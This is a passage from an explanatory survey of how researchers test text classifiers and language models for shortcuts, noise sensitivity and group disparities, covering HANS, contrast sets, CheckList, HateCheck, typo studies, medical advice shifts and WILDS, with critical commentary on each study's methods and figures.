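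Retraining BERT in the ordinary way still gives much the same result. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 52.4% on HANS overall and 9.5% on one group of pairs where the shortcut fails. A method that searches for shortcuts and trains the classifier to rely on them less raised the 9.5% to 54.3%, though results varied widely between training runs. Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, scored 52.3% on HANS in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). A model that guessed or always answered "follows" would score 50%, so this figure alone does not show that Gemma uses the shortcut.

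Evidence on larger models is indirect. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B did best on entailment datasets with high word overlap, but those datasets also differ in other ways, such as sentence length. Some developers now try to remove the word-overlap cue from new datasets. For *SEA-NLI* (2026), filtering lowered the score of a rule based only on word overlap from 57% to 40% on the hard version.

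### Edits that change the right answer

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed having experts make small edits to texts from an existing test set so that the correct label changes. Unlike in a perturbation test, the classifier fails if it keeps its answer. The experts don't see any model's answers, so that they don't tailor the edits to one model's quirks.

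In one film review, an expert changed "it all fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience" to "it creates a deep connection with the audience" and edited a few other phrases. BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones. People scored 94.3% and 93.9% respectively, so the edited reviews were not harder to understand. Across ten datasets for various language tasks, the models' scores fell by 5 to 26 points.

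Gardner and colleagues also report "consistency", the share of cases in which the model is right on the original and on every edited version. For the film reviews it was 77.8%, close to the 79% expected if errors on originals and edits were independent (93.8% accuracy on originals multiplied by 84.2% on edits). *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models, whose consistency stayed within 0.8 points of the product of the two accuracies. Consistency is more informative when it falls well below this product. A program that analyses sentence structure scored 64.7% on originals and 46.0% on edits, which would give about 30%, but its consistency was 17.3%. It apparently favoured linking a phrase to the verb, or to the noun, whatever the phrase said, so it tended to be right on one version and wrong on the other.

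Wang and Song tested four language models in September 2026 on 4,880 film reviews from a similar collection, in which crowd workers had made small edits to reverse the sentiment. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels, was between 91.7% and 94.8%. The models did worst on reviews edited from negative to positive, classifying 78% to 90% of them correctly, compared with 94% to 98% of all other reviews. All four models were wrong on 170 reviews, 83 of which had been edited from negative to positive. The models' explanations for those answers often mentioned leftover criticism or sarcasm. Some of these reviews were probably edited incompletely, which would make their labels wrong.

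### Templates for negation and names

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a method adapted from software testing that covers many suspected weaknesses at once. Some of its tests use simple sentences with known labels. Others change a text in a way that should not matter, such as replacing one person's name with another, or in a way that should have a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

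"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" tested the November 2019 versions of Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's commercial sentiment classifiers, along with BERT and RoBERTa. One template produced sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which should count as positive or neutral. Microsoft's and Amazon's classifiers failed on all of them, Google's on 90.4%, BERT on 84.8% and RoBERTa on 7.2%. Overall accuracy on the standard test did not reveal this gap between BERT and RoBERTa, which scored 92.7% and 94.8%. Swapping people's names changed the label of 2.4% to 15.1% of tweets, depending on the model.

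A high failure rate can also come from a mismatch between the test and the classifier. BERT and RoBERTa failed on over 95% of sentences like "This aircraft is not private", which should be neutral. Negation is probably not the cause, because they also failed on 94.6% and 81.8% of neutral sentences without it, such as "The company is Australian." The models' training data had only positive and negative labels, and the researchers counted an answer as neutral if the confidence in "positive" was between one third and two thirds.

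### Functional tests for hate speech

In *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues applied the same approach to hate speech. They chose 29 functions, or kinds of text that a classifier should handle, based on earlier research and interviews. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) illustrates the approach with "I hate women", which a classifier should label hateful, and "I hate pizza", which it should not. Harder cases include posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. Röttger and colleagues reported critical weaknesses in both research and commercial models.

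Language models' results on those quotations have since varied widely. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5 mislabelled between 77% and 94% of them as hateful. Wang and Song's four models did far better on the whole suite, with balanced accuracy of 95.3% to 96.6%, but one of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still mislabelled 27 of the 173 quotations (16%).

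Wang and Song then looked for differences between target groups that these averages could hide. HateCheck has 325 hateful templates that it fills with each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. For each group, they compared a model's error rate with its average error rate for the other six groups on the same templates. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women more often than those about the other groups, by 8.3 percentage points, and DeepSeek Flash did so by 4.4 points. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you." as not hateful, with the explanation that it expressed personal dislike of an individual, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hateful. The gap was small for the third model and nearly absent for MiniMax. All four models come from Chinese developers, so the result may not extend to other companies' models.

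Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions, with sex listed as a protected characteristic, did not significantly reduce the gap, but it made Hy4 miss more statements about immigrants. The definition does not mention immigration status, and the model cited this omission as a reason.

Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about what counts as hate speech. All four models were wrong on 26 cases, compared with about 2.7 expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of the 26, the target was an individual or a group without protected status, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels such abuse non-hateful, but many readers would call it hateful, as the models did.

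Performance in English does not reliably predict performance in other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, but it leaves out slurs that a group has reclaimed because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) tests Southeast Asian languages. Gemini correctly labelled 93% of the implied insults in Tamil, OpenAI's o3 79% and DeepSeek 29%.

### Sentence structure and subject area

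A language model could also learn to associate the structure of a sentence with its subject area. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give the example of a model that answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question is nonsense, but it has nearly the same sequence of parts of speech as the first.

To control what the models learned, the team trained several versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 sentences built from facts in Wikipedia. Each fact joins two names by a relation, such as "country" for Paris and France. The team treated each relation as a subject area, or domain, with its own sequence of parts of speech. They kept the wording vague so it would not reveal the relation. A sentence about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association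 with France", and the model had to supply the last word.

The main test put a fact from one domain into a sentence structure from another. For example, the model had learned the wording "evidently shares an established relationship with" for artistic genres, and the test used that wording with Paris, where the expected answer was still "France". Other tests replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words while keeping the order of the parts of speech, or used paraphrases that changed the structure. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, the 13-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions.

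| Version | Wording for the "country" domain | Own domain | Other domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 13% | 24% |
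| Paraphrase | "a fundamental association exists between" | 84% | 50% |

The team trained six models, in three sizes, with and without earlier training to follow instructions. With the training wording, accuracy was 91% to 94% when structure and domain matched and 35% to 51% when they did not, an average drop of 51 percentage points. The drop was no smaller for larger models, but they were more accurate on paraphrases in the original domain, where the smallest instruction-following model scored only 53%.

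The drop is large and appears in every model, but it isn't clear that sentence structure alone causes it. The random-word sentences keep the parts of speech, so a model that relied only on structure should do well on them in the original domain, but none of the six scored above 28%. The synonym and antonym versions also keep small words such as "is" and "a", which the random version mostly loses and the models may have relied on. In the antonym example, "France" is a reasonable answer because to "lack a superficial detachment" is nearly the same as to have an association, though Shaib and colleagues take the high scores on antonyms as a sign that structure can override meaning.

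A more serious problem is that the vague sentences don't specify which fact should complete them. During training, the wording was often the only clue that the answer should be a country and not, say, a capital. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter model completed "United Kingdom is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" with "England". The team counted this as wrong because the expected answer was "London", but the model had learned this wording from sentences that ended in countries. The experiment shows that models readily link wording to a domain when little else distinguishes the domains, but not whether they would still rely on that link when a sentence's meaning is clear.

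Shaib and colleagues also tested released models, using tweets for sentiment and sentence pairs for entailment. They took instructions from FlanV2, a training collection that presents each task in a fixed set of wordings. They could not know exactly which wordings a model had seen with which texts, so they counted a combination of wording and text as "in-domain" if the model answered it correctly and as "cross-domain" otherwise. They then replaced words in the instructions with synonyms and measured accuracy again.

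| Model | Tweets: in-domain → cross-domain | Entailment: in-domain → cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% → 48% | 61% → 46% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 44% → 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% → 44% | 53% → 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% → 33% | 84% → 81% |

OLMo-2 and both GPT models show the drop, while Llama 4 shows almost no drop with synonyms. But the sorting rule would probably produce a drop in any model that is sensitive to wording, because a close copy of an instruction that led to a right answer will usually do better than a close copy of one that led to a wrong answer, whatever the reason. The samples also look small, since all of GPT-4o mini's scores on tweets are multiples of an eighth or a ninth and may come from as few as eight and nine prompts.

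Of the four models, only OLMo-2 is known to have been trained on these data, and Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. There is therefore little evidence that models in use in 2026 tie sentence structure to subject area.

### From a failed template to what a model has learned

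Researchers often treat failure on a template as evidence of a particular shortcut. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), for example, takes poor performance on HANS as a sign that a model is probably using word overlap. This is plausible for BERT, because nearly all its errors were the kind that relying on word overlap would produce. But those errors don't by themselves show that BERT can't tell who did what to whom.

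McCoy and colleagues argue against that conclusion. BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require it to distinguish subjects from objects. They think BERT had this information but had not learned from MNLI to use it for entailment. Newer models also handle grammar well. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), language models scored at least 90% on 115 of 128 grammar templates. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* raised Gemma's HANS score from 52.3% to 54.9% by amplifying parts of the model that help it process sentence structure. This gain is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' explanation, but it is very small.

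McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs in the style of HANS to MNLI and retrained BERT, whose accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%. But BERT had partly learned the templates. When the team excluded from the added pairs any passive sentences whose active version does follow, BERT's accuracy on such sentences fell from 100% to 0%, probably because every remaining passive had the opposite label. The added pairs also helped with comparative sentences from a different study. Where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short pairs, but only from 26% to 33% on longer ones.

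Critics often object that templates produce unusual text. "The senators paid in the office danced" is grammatical, but hardly anyone writes like that. Crowd workers were right on only 76% of HANS pairs, even after the team excluded the 105 of 200 participants who had failed simple control questions. Linguists scored 97%. Some of the pairs are therefore so hard for people that they don't count as adversarial inputs. But difficulty doesn't explain BERT's results, because the crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%), while BERT failed almost only when it did not.

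A large number of sentences can also make a result look more general than it is, because sentences from one template all test nearly the same thing. On HANS pairs where the shortcut fails, BERT scored 0% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects but 39% on sentences with "and", so its average depends on which templates the researchers included. Models can also pick up on a template's phrasing, which is why *CausalFlip* (2026) uses two different forms for its questions.

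Researchers can check whether a result depends on templates by rewriting the sentences freely. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage in training at which language models do worse than chance at choosing between two names in a prompt. The effect first appeared on templated sentences and persisted on 34 individually written sentences with varied structure, where accuracy was between 3% and 15%. Although the sample is small, it tests whether the templates caused the effect more directly than thousands more sentences from the same templates would.

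The most convincing way to confirm a suspected shortcut is to change the training data and see whether the behaviour changes too. In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), researchers investigated why the language model Tülu 3 adds "I hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part maths problems. The model never used the phrase when they removed it from the training examples, and its use of the phrase varied when they changed the share of examples that contained it.

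## Experiments with everyday variation in wording and spelling

Everyday text rarely resembles the sentences in researchers' templates. Nearly everyone mistypes, people leave out capitals and full stops, scanners misread letters, and anxious patients hedge what they say. These variations are not meant to mislead a classifier, and human readers can usually cope with them. They may still cause a classifier to make errors, because the tokenizer can split a misspelt word into different word pieces, with different embeddings, from those of the intended word.

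### Real and simulated typos

Researchers call this kind of accidental variation noise, and they either collect it or simulate it. Collected noise consists of errors that people really made, such as the misspellings Belinkov and Bisk used in part of their 2018 work on machine translation. Most recent studies simulate noise with a program that adds errors to clean text. This takes little effort, works on any labelled text and lets researchers set the exact number of errors. The resulting texts are still crafted, but unlike TextFooler, the program doesn't search for changes that fool the model. Failure rates therefore depend on how much noise the researchers add and how closely it resembles real errors.

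The simplest programs for simulating typos change random characters. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a more realistic one for 12 languages. It picks words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter one. It then replaces a character with one from a neighbouring key, adds a character, drops one, or swaps two adjacent characters that a typist would type with different hands, as in "furioulsy". On average, English-speaking judges found 10 of 15 sentences with these typos natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with random errors.

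The team also inserted real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history into the same test texts. The table shows how accurately Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, solved arithmetic word problems in four languages.

| Typos per 100 words | Random errors | Keyboard simulation | Wikipedia misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| 40 | 26.0% | 42.7% | 36.2% |
| 70 | 12.0% | 38.8% | 16.4% |

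At 10 typos per 100 words, the keyboard simulation and the real misspellings did about the same damage, but at higher rates the real misspellings did much more. Zhao and colleagues write that the effect of their simulation generally lies between those of the other two methods, but in their own results it did the least harm in 12 of 15 comparisons across five tasks and three typo rates.

Simulated typos may therefore understate the effect of real ones. But the Wikipedia collection also includes edits that replaced a word with one that means something different, which can change the right answer, so some of the extra damage may not be due to misspelling. Hardly anyone makes 40 typos per 100 words, so the first row is the most relevant to ordinary use, and the simulation looks adequate there.

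### Entailment, arithmetic and language

Zhao and colleagues used the keyboard simulation to test 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters on entailment, multiple-choice questions, arithmetic and translation. They put typos only in the test texts, not in the instructions, and left numbers intact.

Typos had little effect on entailment scores. With 10 typos per 100 words, the average score of the Qwen models barely changed, and even at 70 typos the OLMo models, trained mostly on English, lost less than 10 points. Arithmetic scores dropped more. The Qwen models fell from about 40% to about 27% with 70 typos per 100 words, and the instruction-tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% with 40. The team suggests that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification, which is plausible because a single misread word can make every later step wrong.

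Part of the difference, however, comes from guessing. A model that guesses gets about a third of entailment questions right, because they have only three possible answers, but almost no arithmetic problems. As the typo rate rose from 10 to 70 per 100 words, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 43.2% on entailment and from 53.8% to 38.8% on arithmetic. Its margin over guessing shrank by more than half on entailment (from about 22 points to 10) and by just over a quarter on arithmetic, so by this measure typos hurt the model more on entailment.

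Typos also did more harm in some languages than in others. With 10 typos per 100 words, the three model families' English scores ranged from 2% higher to 5.6% lower than on clean text. Their Bengali scores fell by between 5.9% and 17.5%. Their Russian scores fell by between 4.7% and 15.8%, even though developers have plenty of Russian training text, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues think familiarity with the Latin script also helps.

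Misspellings tended to lower the scores of larger models less. The relative loss was 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model and 3.7% for the largest. OLMo showed a similar pattern, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Adding more worked examples to the prompt raised scores but did not narrow the gap between clean and misspelt text. All these models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, which may well handle misspellings better.

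### Requests to a voice assistant

An intent classifier sorts requests by what the user wants, such as setting an alarm. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 models whose weights anyone can download, with 135 million to 9 billion parameters. To measure the effect of noise, they used 500 requests to a voice assistant, with 60 possible intents. Each model labelled the original requests and four altered versions: one with typos, one without punctuation, one all in lower case, and one with neighbouring words swapped. The researchers generated the random changes with only one random seed.

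Ganesh and colleagues concentrated on the 28 models that labelled more than 30% of the original requests correctly. Swapping words lowered these models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average and 6.4 at most, while removing punctuation made almost no difference. Converting the requests to lower case left the accuracy of all 28 models exactly the same, which suggests that the requests were already in lower case. If so, this test does not support the researchers' conclusion that lower case is harmless for this task.

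Typos had the largest effect, and it varied widely between models. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 lost 6.9 points of accuracy. The table gives the losses of three other models, and its last column shows each model's accuracy on the original requests minus its loss.

| Model | Original requests | Loss from typos | With typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 points | 61.1% |
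| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 points | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 points | 25.9% |

Accuracy on clean text did not predict how much accuracy a model lost to typos. The most accurate of the 41 models on clean text, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ganesh and colleagues therefore recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for users who make many typos. But with typos the two models differ by only one point, and with 500 requests the margin of error on each figure is about four points. A second random draw might reverse their order, so a developer who expects typos has little reason to prefer either.

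Some of the losses may come from the restrictions on answers rather than from misread requests. The models could write at most 20 tokens, and the answer had to match the name of an intent exactly. A smaller DeepSeek model scored zero even on the original requests because it used all 20 tokens on reasoning before reaching an answer. The DeepSeek model in the table also learned from a reasoning model, so typos may have led it to write more before answering.

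### Students' answers

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, by Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), examines how the language model Qwen2.5-72B grades short answers to school science questions. The model received the question, a reference answer, the student's answer and a grading scale. On the simplest scale, correct or incorrect, it agreed with the human grade in 76% of cases. The team then altered the students' answers with typos, simulated scanning errors, synonyms, paraphrases and extra words.

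Typos, scanning errors and extra words all lowered the model's agreement with the human grades, but synonyms lowered it most, even though a teacher would accept a synonym more readily than a misspelling. Two examples that Deng and colleagues print suggest that the program meant to insert synonyms was at fault, because it changed the meaning of answers or made them unintelligible. In one, it changed "The motor will go on" to "The alarm will go off", which the model correctly marked wrong because the question was about a motor. In the other, it turned a clear answer about the hardness of topaz into gibberish that included the phrase "none others them same materials".

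These are the same faults people found in TextFooler's substitutions, and here too they make the model look less reliable than it is. Paraphrases, which also change the wording but are more likely to keep the meaning, had a negligible or slightly positive effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that synonyms that keep the meaning do more damage than typos. To find out whether they do, someone would have to regrade the altered answers by hand.

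The model made one real mistake in the topaz example when it explained that the student had chosen quartz, a word that does not appear in the altered answer.

### The flip rate

Most of these results are changes in average accuracy, which can stay almost constant while many individual labels change. The flip rate counts the labels that change. If *x_i* is one of *n* texts and *x_i′* is its altered version, then

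flip rate = (number of texts for which *f(x_i) ≠ f(x_i′)*) / *n*.

Suppose a classifier labels messages "urgent" or "not urgent" and labels 80 of 100 correctly. After a program adds typos, the classifier gets 10 of those 80 wrong but 8 of the other 20 right. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, but 18 messages have a new label, so the flip rate is 18%. The attack success rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, because it excludes the 8 messages that went from wrong to right.

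Ganesh and colleagues report only accuracy, so the small drop in accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could mean that typos changed few of its answers, or that they changed many but corrected nearly as many as they made wrong. The second is quite possible where categories overlap. For 21 of the 41 models, the most common error was confusing requests to play music with questions about music, and a typo could easily change which of these two categories a model chooses.

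The flip rate can be calculated without correct labels, which is useful when experts have labelled only some of the texts. But it needs a baseline, because many language models choose their words partly at random and may answer differently when given the same text twice. Deng and colleagues had their model grade each unaltered answer ten times. With two grades to choose from, about 14% of the answers got different grades across the ten runs, and with five grades 46% did. If running the classifier again on the unaltered texts would flip 12 of the 100 messages, only about 6 of the 18 flips above are due to the typos.

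The typos would be more dangerous if 15 of the 18 flips went from "urgent" to "not urgent" than if the flips were evenly split between the two directions.

### Patients' messages

The most detailed study of direction concerns medical advice. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, took questions that patients had posted on Reddit, along with cancer cases that GPT-4 had written, each with a message from the patient. They excluded conditions for which the patient's gender matters, such as prostate cancer. This left 208 cases by their table, though elsewhere they give the number as 225. They made nine altered versions of each case:

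- two changed the patient's gender or removed references to it;
- two made the message sound uncertain ("I think", "maybe") or more colourful ("Oh god", "really");
- three turned full stops into exclamation marks, or put the whole text in upper or lower case;
- one inserted or replaced letters at 3% of the character positions, and one added spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of them.

GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each version three times in the role of a doctor. A separate run of the smaller Llama model then recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

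The main measure, the treatment shift rate, is a flip rate for this advice. Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted from it the rate at which the advice changed when the models answered the original message again. The table gives the remaining effect, in percentage points, on advice to manage at home. The last column covers only cases for which clinicians had supplied the right answer.

| Change to the text | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
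|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

All nine changes shifted this advice, by seven to eight points on average. The effects on advice to see a clinician or have a test were smaller, mostly between one and three points. Colourful language had the largest effect on all three kinds of advice. If the first two columns are shares of the same cases, about half of the shifts in advice caused by colourful language were towards less care, while most of those caused by typos were towards more care.

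More patients were wrongly told to stay at home, but overall accuracy did not change, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed the shift in the type of error. The study's lead author told Medical Economics that failing to recommend a visit when the patient needs one is much more harmful than recommending an unnecessary one.

Under most of the changes, advice to see a clinician shifted more often for women than for men, and the models more often wrongly told women not to go. Advice to manage at home shifted more often for men, but the models still gave it wrongly to women more often. The gap was particularly large after the program added extra spaces, when the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

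That last figure needs checking because, in the article's example of a text with extra spaces, the word "male" appears twice in the middle of a female patient's message, once inside the word "developed". The example that should have no gender markers also lists the patient's gender as "male". These may be printing errors, but if the models received the texts in this form, the messages with extra spaces also gave them false information about the patient's gender.

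The team also had each model guess the patient's gender from texts without gender markers. The advice differed between patients the model guessed were men and those it guessed were women, but this doesn't prove that the guess influenced the advice. Even the best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, and the guesses may reflect the type of illness. For example, GPT-4 didn't recommend urgent action for any of the cancer patients it guessed were women, but that could be because it guessed "female" for the milder cases.

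Gourabathina and colleagues intended the altered texts to represent groups of patients, such as people with health anxiety, limited English or little experience of computers, but no such patients wrote any of the messages. People learning English make errors in grammar and word choice, not random insertions like the "feWw" in one example. The results show that the models' advice depends on features of the text that should be irrelevant, but they don't measure how large the effect is for any of these groups. In future work, the team plans to use variation that real people produce.

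In a separate experiment with 1,333 medical cases, the same models had to name the disease. Average accuracy did fall in this one, by about 7 points. The loss was almost the same when the model read a written case (7.5 points) as when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns (7.6 points), although the authors conclude that the problems are worse in conversation. The loss was also similar for every kind of change, from swapped gender to lower case. Such different changes would not normally lower accuracy by similar amounts, so the loss may come partly from something that all the altered runs had in common.

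### Comparison with human readers

Doctors' advice may also depend on how a patient writes. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) therefore gave 800 texts, including originals and altered versions, to 36 medical students and four language models. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The models advised managing at home about 37 percentage points less often than the students did. The researchers also conclude that changes in gender and style affect the models more than the students.

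This conclusion rests on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the altered one. A high value is taken as a sign of stable advice. But mutual information is also low when someone gives nearly the same answer to every case, and the models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that says "no" to managing at home for 98% of patients and never changes its answer scores only 0.14 bits. A student who says "no" for half of them and changes one answer in five scores 0.28 bits. The student would appear twice as stable as the model despite being the only one to change any answers. Comparing the two groups' flip rates, the share of answers that changed, would be fairer.

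The students did, however, recommend more self-management and fewer tests when they read a case as a conversation between two AI agents, or as a summary of that conversation, than when they read the original description. The models' advice did not shift in this way. The authors point out that such rewriting may hide or play down clinical details, in which case the students may have responded sensibly to the information they had left.

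## Failures found in unaltered texts

Researchers can look for patterns in a model's errors on unaltered texts. They can divide a labelled test set by what the texts mention, who wrote them, or whether they contain a suspected cue. They can also start without labels by picking out texts on which two models disagree.

### Accuracy by group

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift. One of them, CivilComments, contains about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowd workers read each comment, and the majority decided whether it was toxic. The workers also recorded which, if any, of eight identities the comment mentioned: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, another religion, Black or White. Splitting the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic gives 16 overlapping groups.

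A DistilBERT model trained on some of these comments and tested on comments from other articles had an average accuracy of 92.2% but a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%.

The classifier did worse on toxic comments than on harmless ones. For example, it caught only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam. A spurious correlation, in which the classifier treats the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity, would instead cause false alarms on harmless comments. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, so a classifier trained for average accuracy can score higher by favouring "non-toxic". When the researchers showed it toxic and non-toxic comments equally often during training, its worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and its average fell to 89.8%. This narrowed the gap between the two from 36 points to 21, even though the method ignores identities.

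The false alarms are easier to see in a classifier trained to balance its errors on the two labels.

| Identity mentioned | Harmless comments marked toxic | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 27.8% | 20.4% |
| White | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| LGBTQ | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Muslim | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Other religions | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Male | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Female | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Christian | 7.4% | 30.8% |

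The false positive rate for comments that mention Black people is nearly four times the rate for comments that mention Christians. Part of the difference is that the classifier labels comments toxic more readily when they mention race, since it also misses fewer of the toxic comments about Black and White people. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because the average of the false positive and false negative rates is also higher for comments that mention Black people (24%) than for those that mention Christians (19%).

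Some of the remaining difference may come from the labels. *WILDS* points out that annotators might disagree more often about comments on certain groups. In one comment in the data, the writer asks what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing. The crowd workers labelled it non-toxic, but a moderator could easily disagree.

The groups also depend on whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it, so these figures do not show how the classifier treats Black commenters. Worst-group accuracy is noisy because it is the lowest of 16 accuracies. The first classifier's was 56.0% on the test set but 50.5% on a separate validation set.

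Sending uncertain comments to human moderators may not close the gap. According to *WILDS*, a 2021 study found that letting a classifier abstain when unsure can further reduce its accuracy on minority groups.

Another of the datasets groups Amazon reviews by author, and the classifier predicts each review's star rating, from one to five. On reviewers who were not in the training data, its average accuracy was 71.9%, but for one reviewer in ten it was 53.8% or lower.

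Chance alone would make accuracy vary somewhat between reviewers. If the classifier were equally accurate for everyone and each person had written 50 reviews, the 10th percentile of accuracy would be about 64%. It would fall to 54% only if each person had written about ten reviews.

A more serious doubt is whether people could do better than the classifier. One reviewer in the data complains that the colour of some shoes "fades very quickly" but gives them five stars. Nobody could reliably guess that rating from the text. Reviews like this will lower the classifier's accuracy even though they are not adversarial inputs.

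These two datasets are not typical, because *WILDS* chose datasets with large drops in performance and left out others where the drop was small.

### Accuracy with and without a cue

HANS tests whether models rely on word overlap, a shortcut that requires comparing two sentences. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that one of the sentences alone is often enough to predict the answer.

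They studied MNLI and a similar entailment dataset, SNLI. To make them, crowd workers read a sentence, called the premise, and wrote three more, called hypotheses. One had to be true if the premise was true (entailment), one might be true (neutral), and one had to be false (contradiction). Sentences written for a dataset are less natural than online comments, but the workers weren't trying to mislead a model.

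The team trained fastText, a simple program that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text, on the hypotheses without their premises. It can't determine whether a hypothesis follows from a premise it isn't given, so it should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time on SNLI. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MNLI's two test sets, where the most common label is right about 35% of the time.

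To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word *w* and label *c*:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ *p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*c*)) ].

This is zero if the word is as common with that label as with the others. If the three labels are equally common and a word appears only in contradictions, the value is log 3, or about 1.1. The team added 100 to each count to keep rare words from topping the list.

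The results suggest that the workers saved time by using a few simple strategies. They often wrote contradictions by using "nobody", "no" or "never", or by saying that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They wrote sentences that might be true by adding a reason or an adjective. They wrote entailments by choosing a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

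Length was also a cue. Half of SNLI's hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Even the most informative words each appear in at most 8% of the hypotheses with their label, so a classifier has to combine many weak cues to reach 67% accuracy.

The team then divided each test set into pairs that fastText had labelled correctly ("Easy") and pairs it had mislabelled ("Hard"), and tested three of the best entailment models of the time, which saw both sentences in each pair.

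| Model | SNLI: Easy | SNLI: Hard | MNLI: Easy | MNLI: Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

(The MNLI columns are for the test set drawn from the same kinds of sources as the training data.)

Accuracy was 21 to 30 points lower on the Hard pairs. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on the cues and that most of their success comes from the Easy pairs. The second point is weaker than it looks, because Easy pairs make up about 67% of SNLI and supply about 72% of DIIN's correct answers. On the Hard pairs, all three models still scored far above the one third expected from guessing, so they must have made some use of the premise.

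The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. The Hard pairs are those that one classifier got wrong, so they include mislabeled pairs and difficult cases as well as pairs that lack a cue or whose cue points to the wrong label. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how well people do on the Hard pairs.

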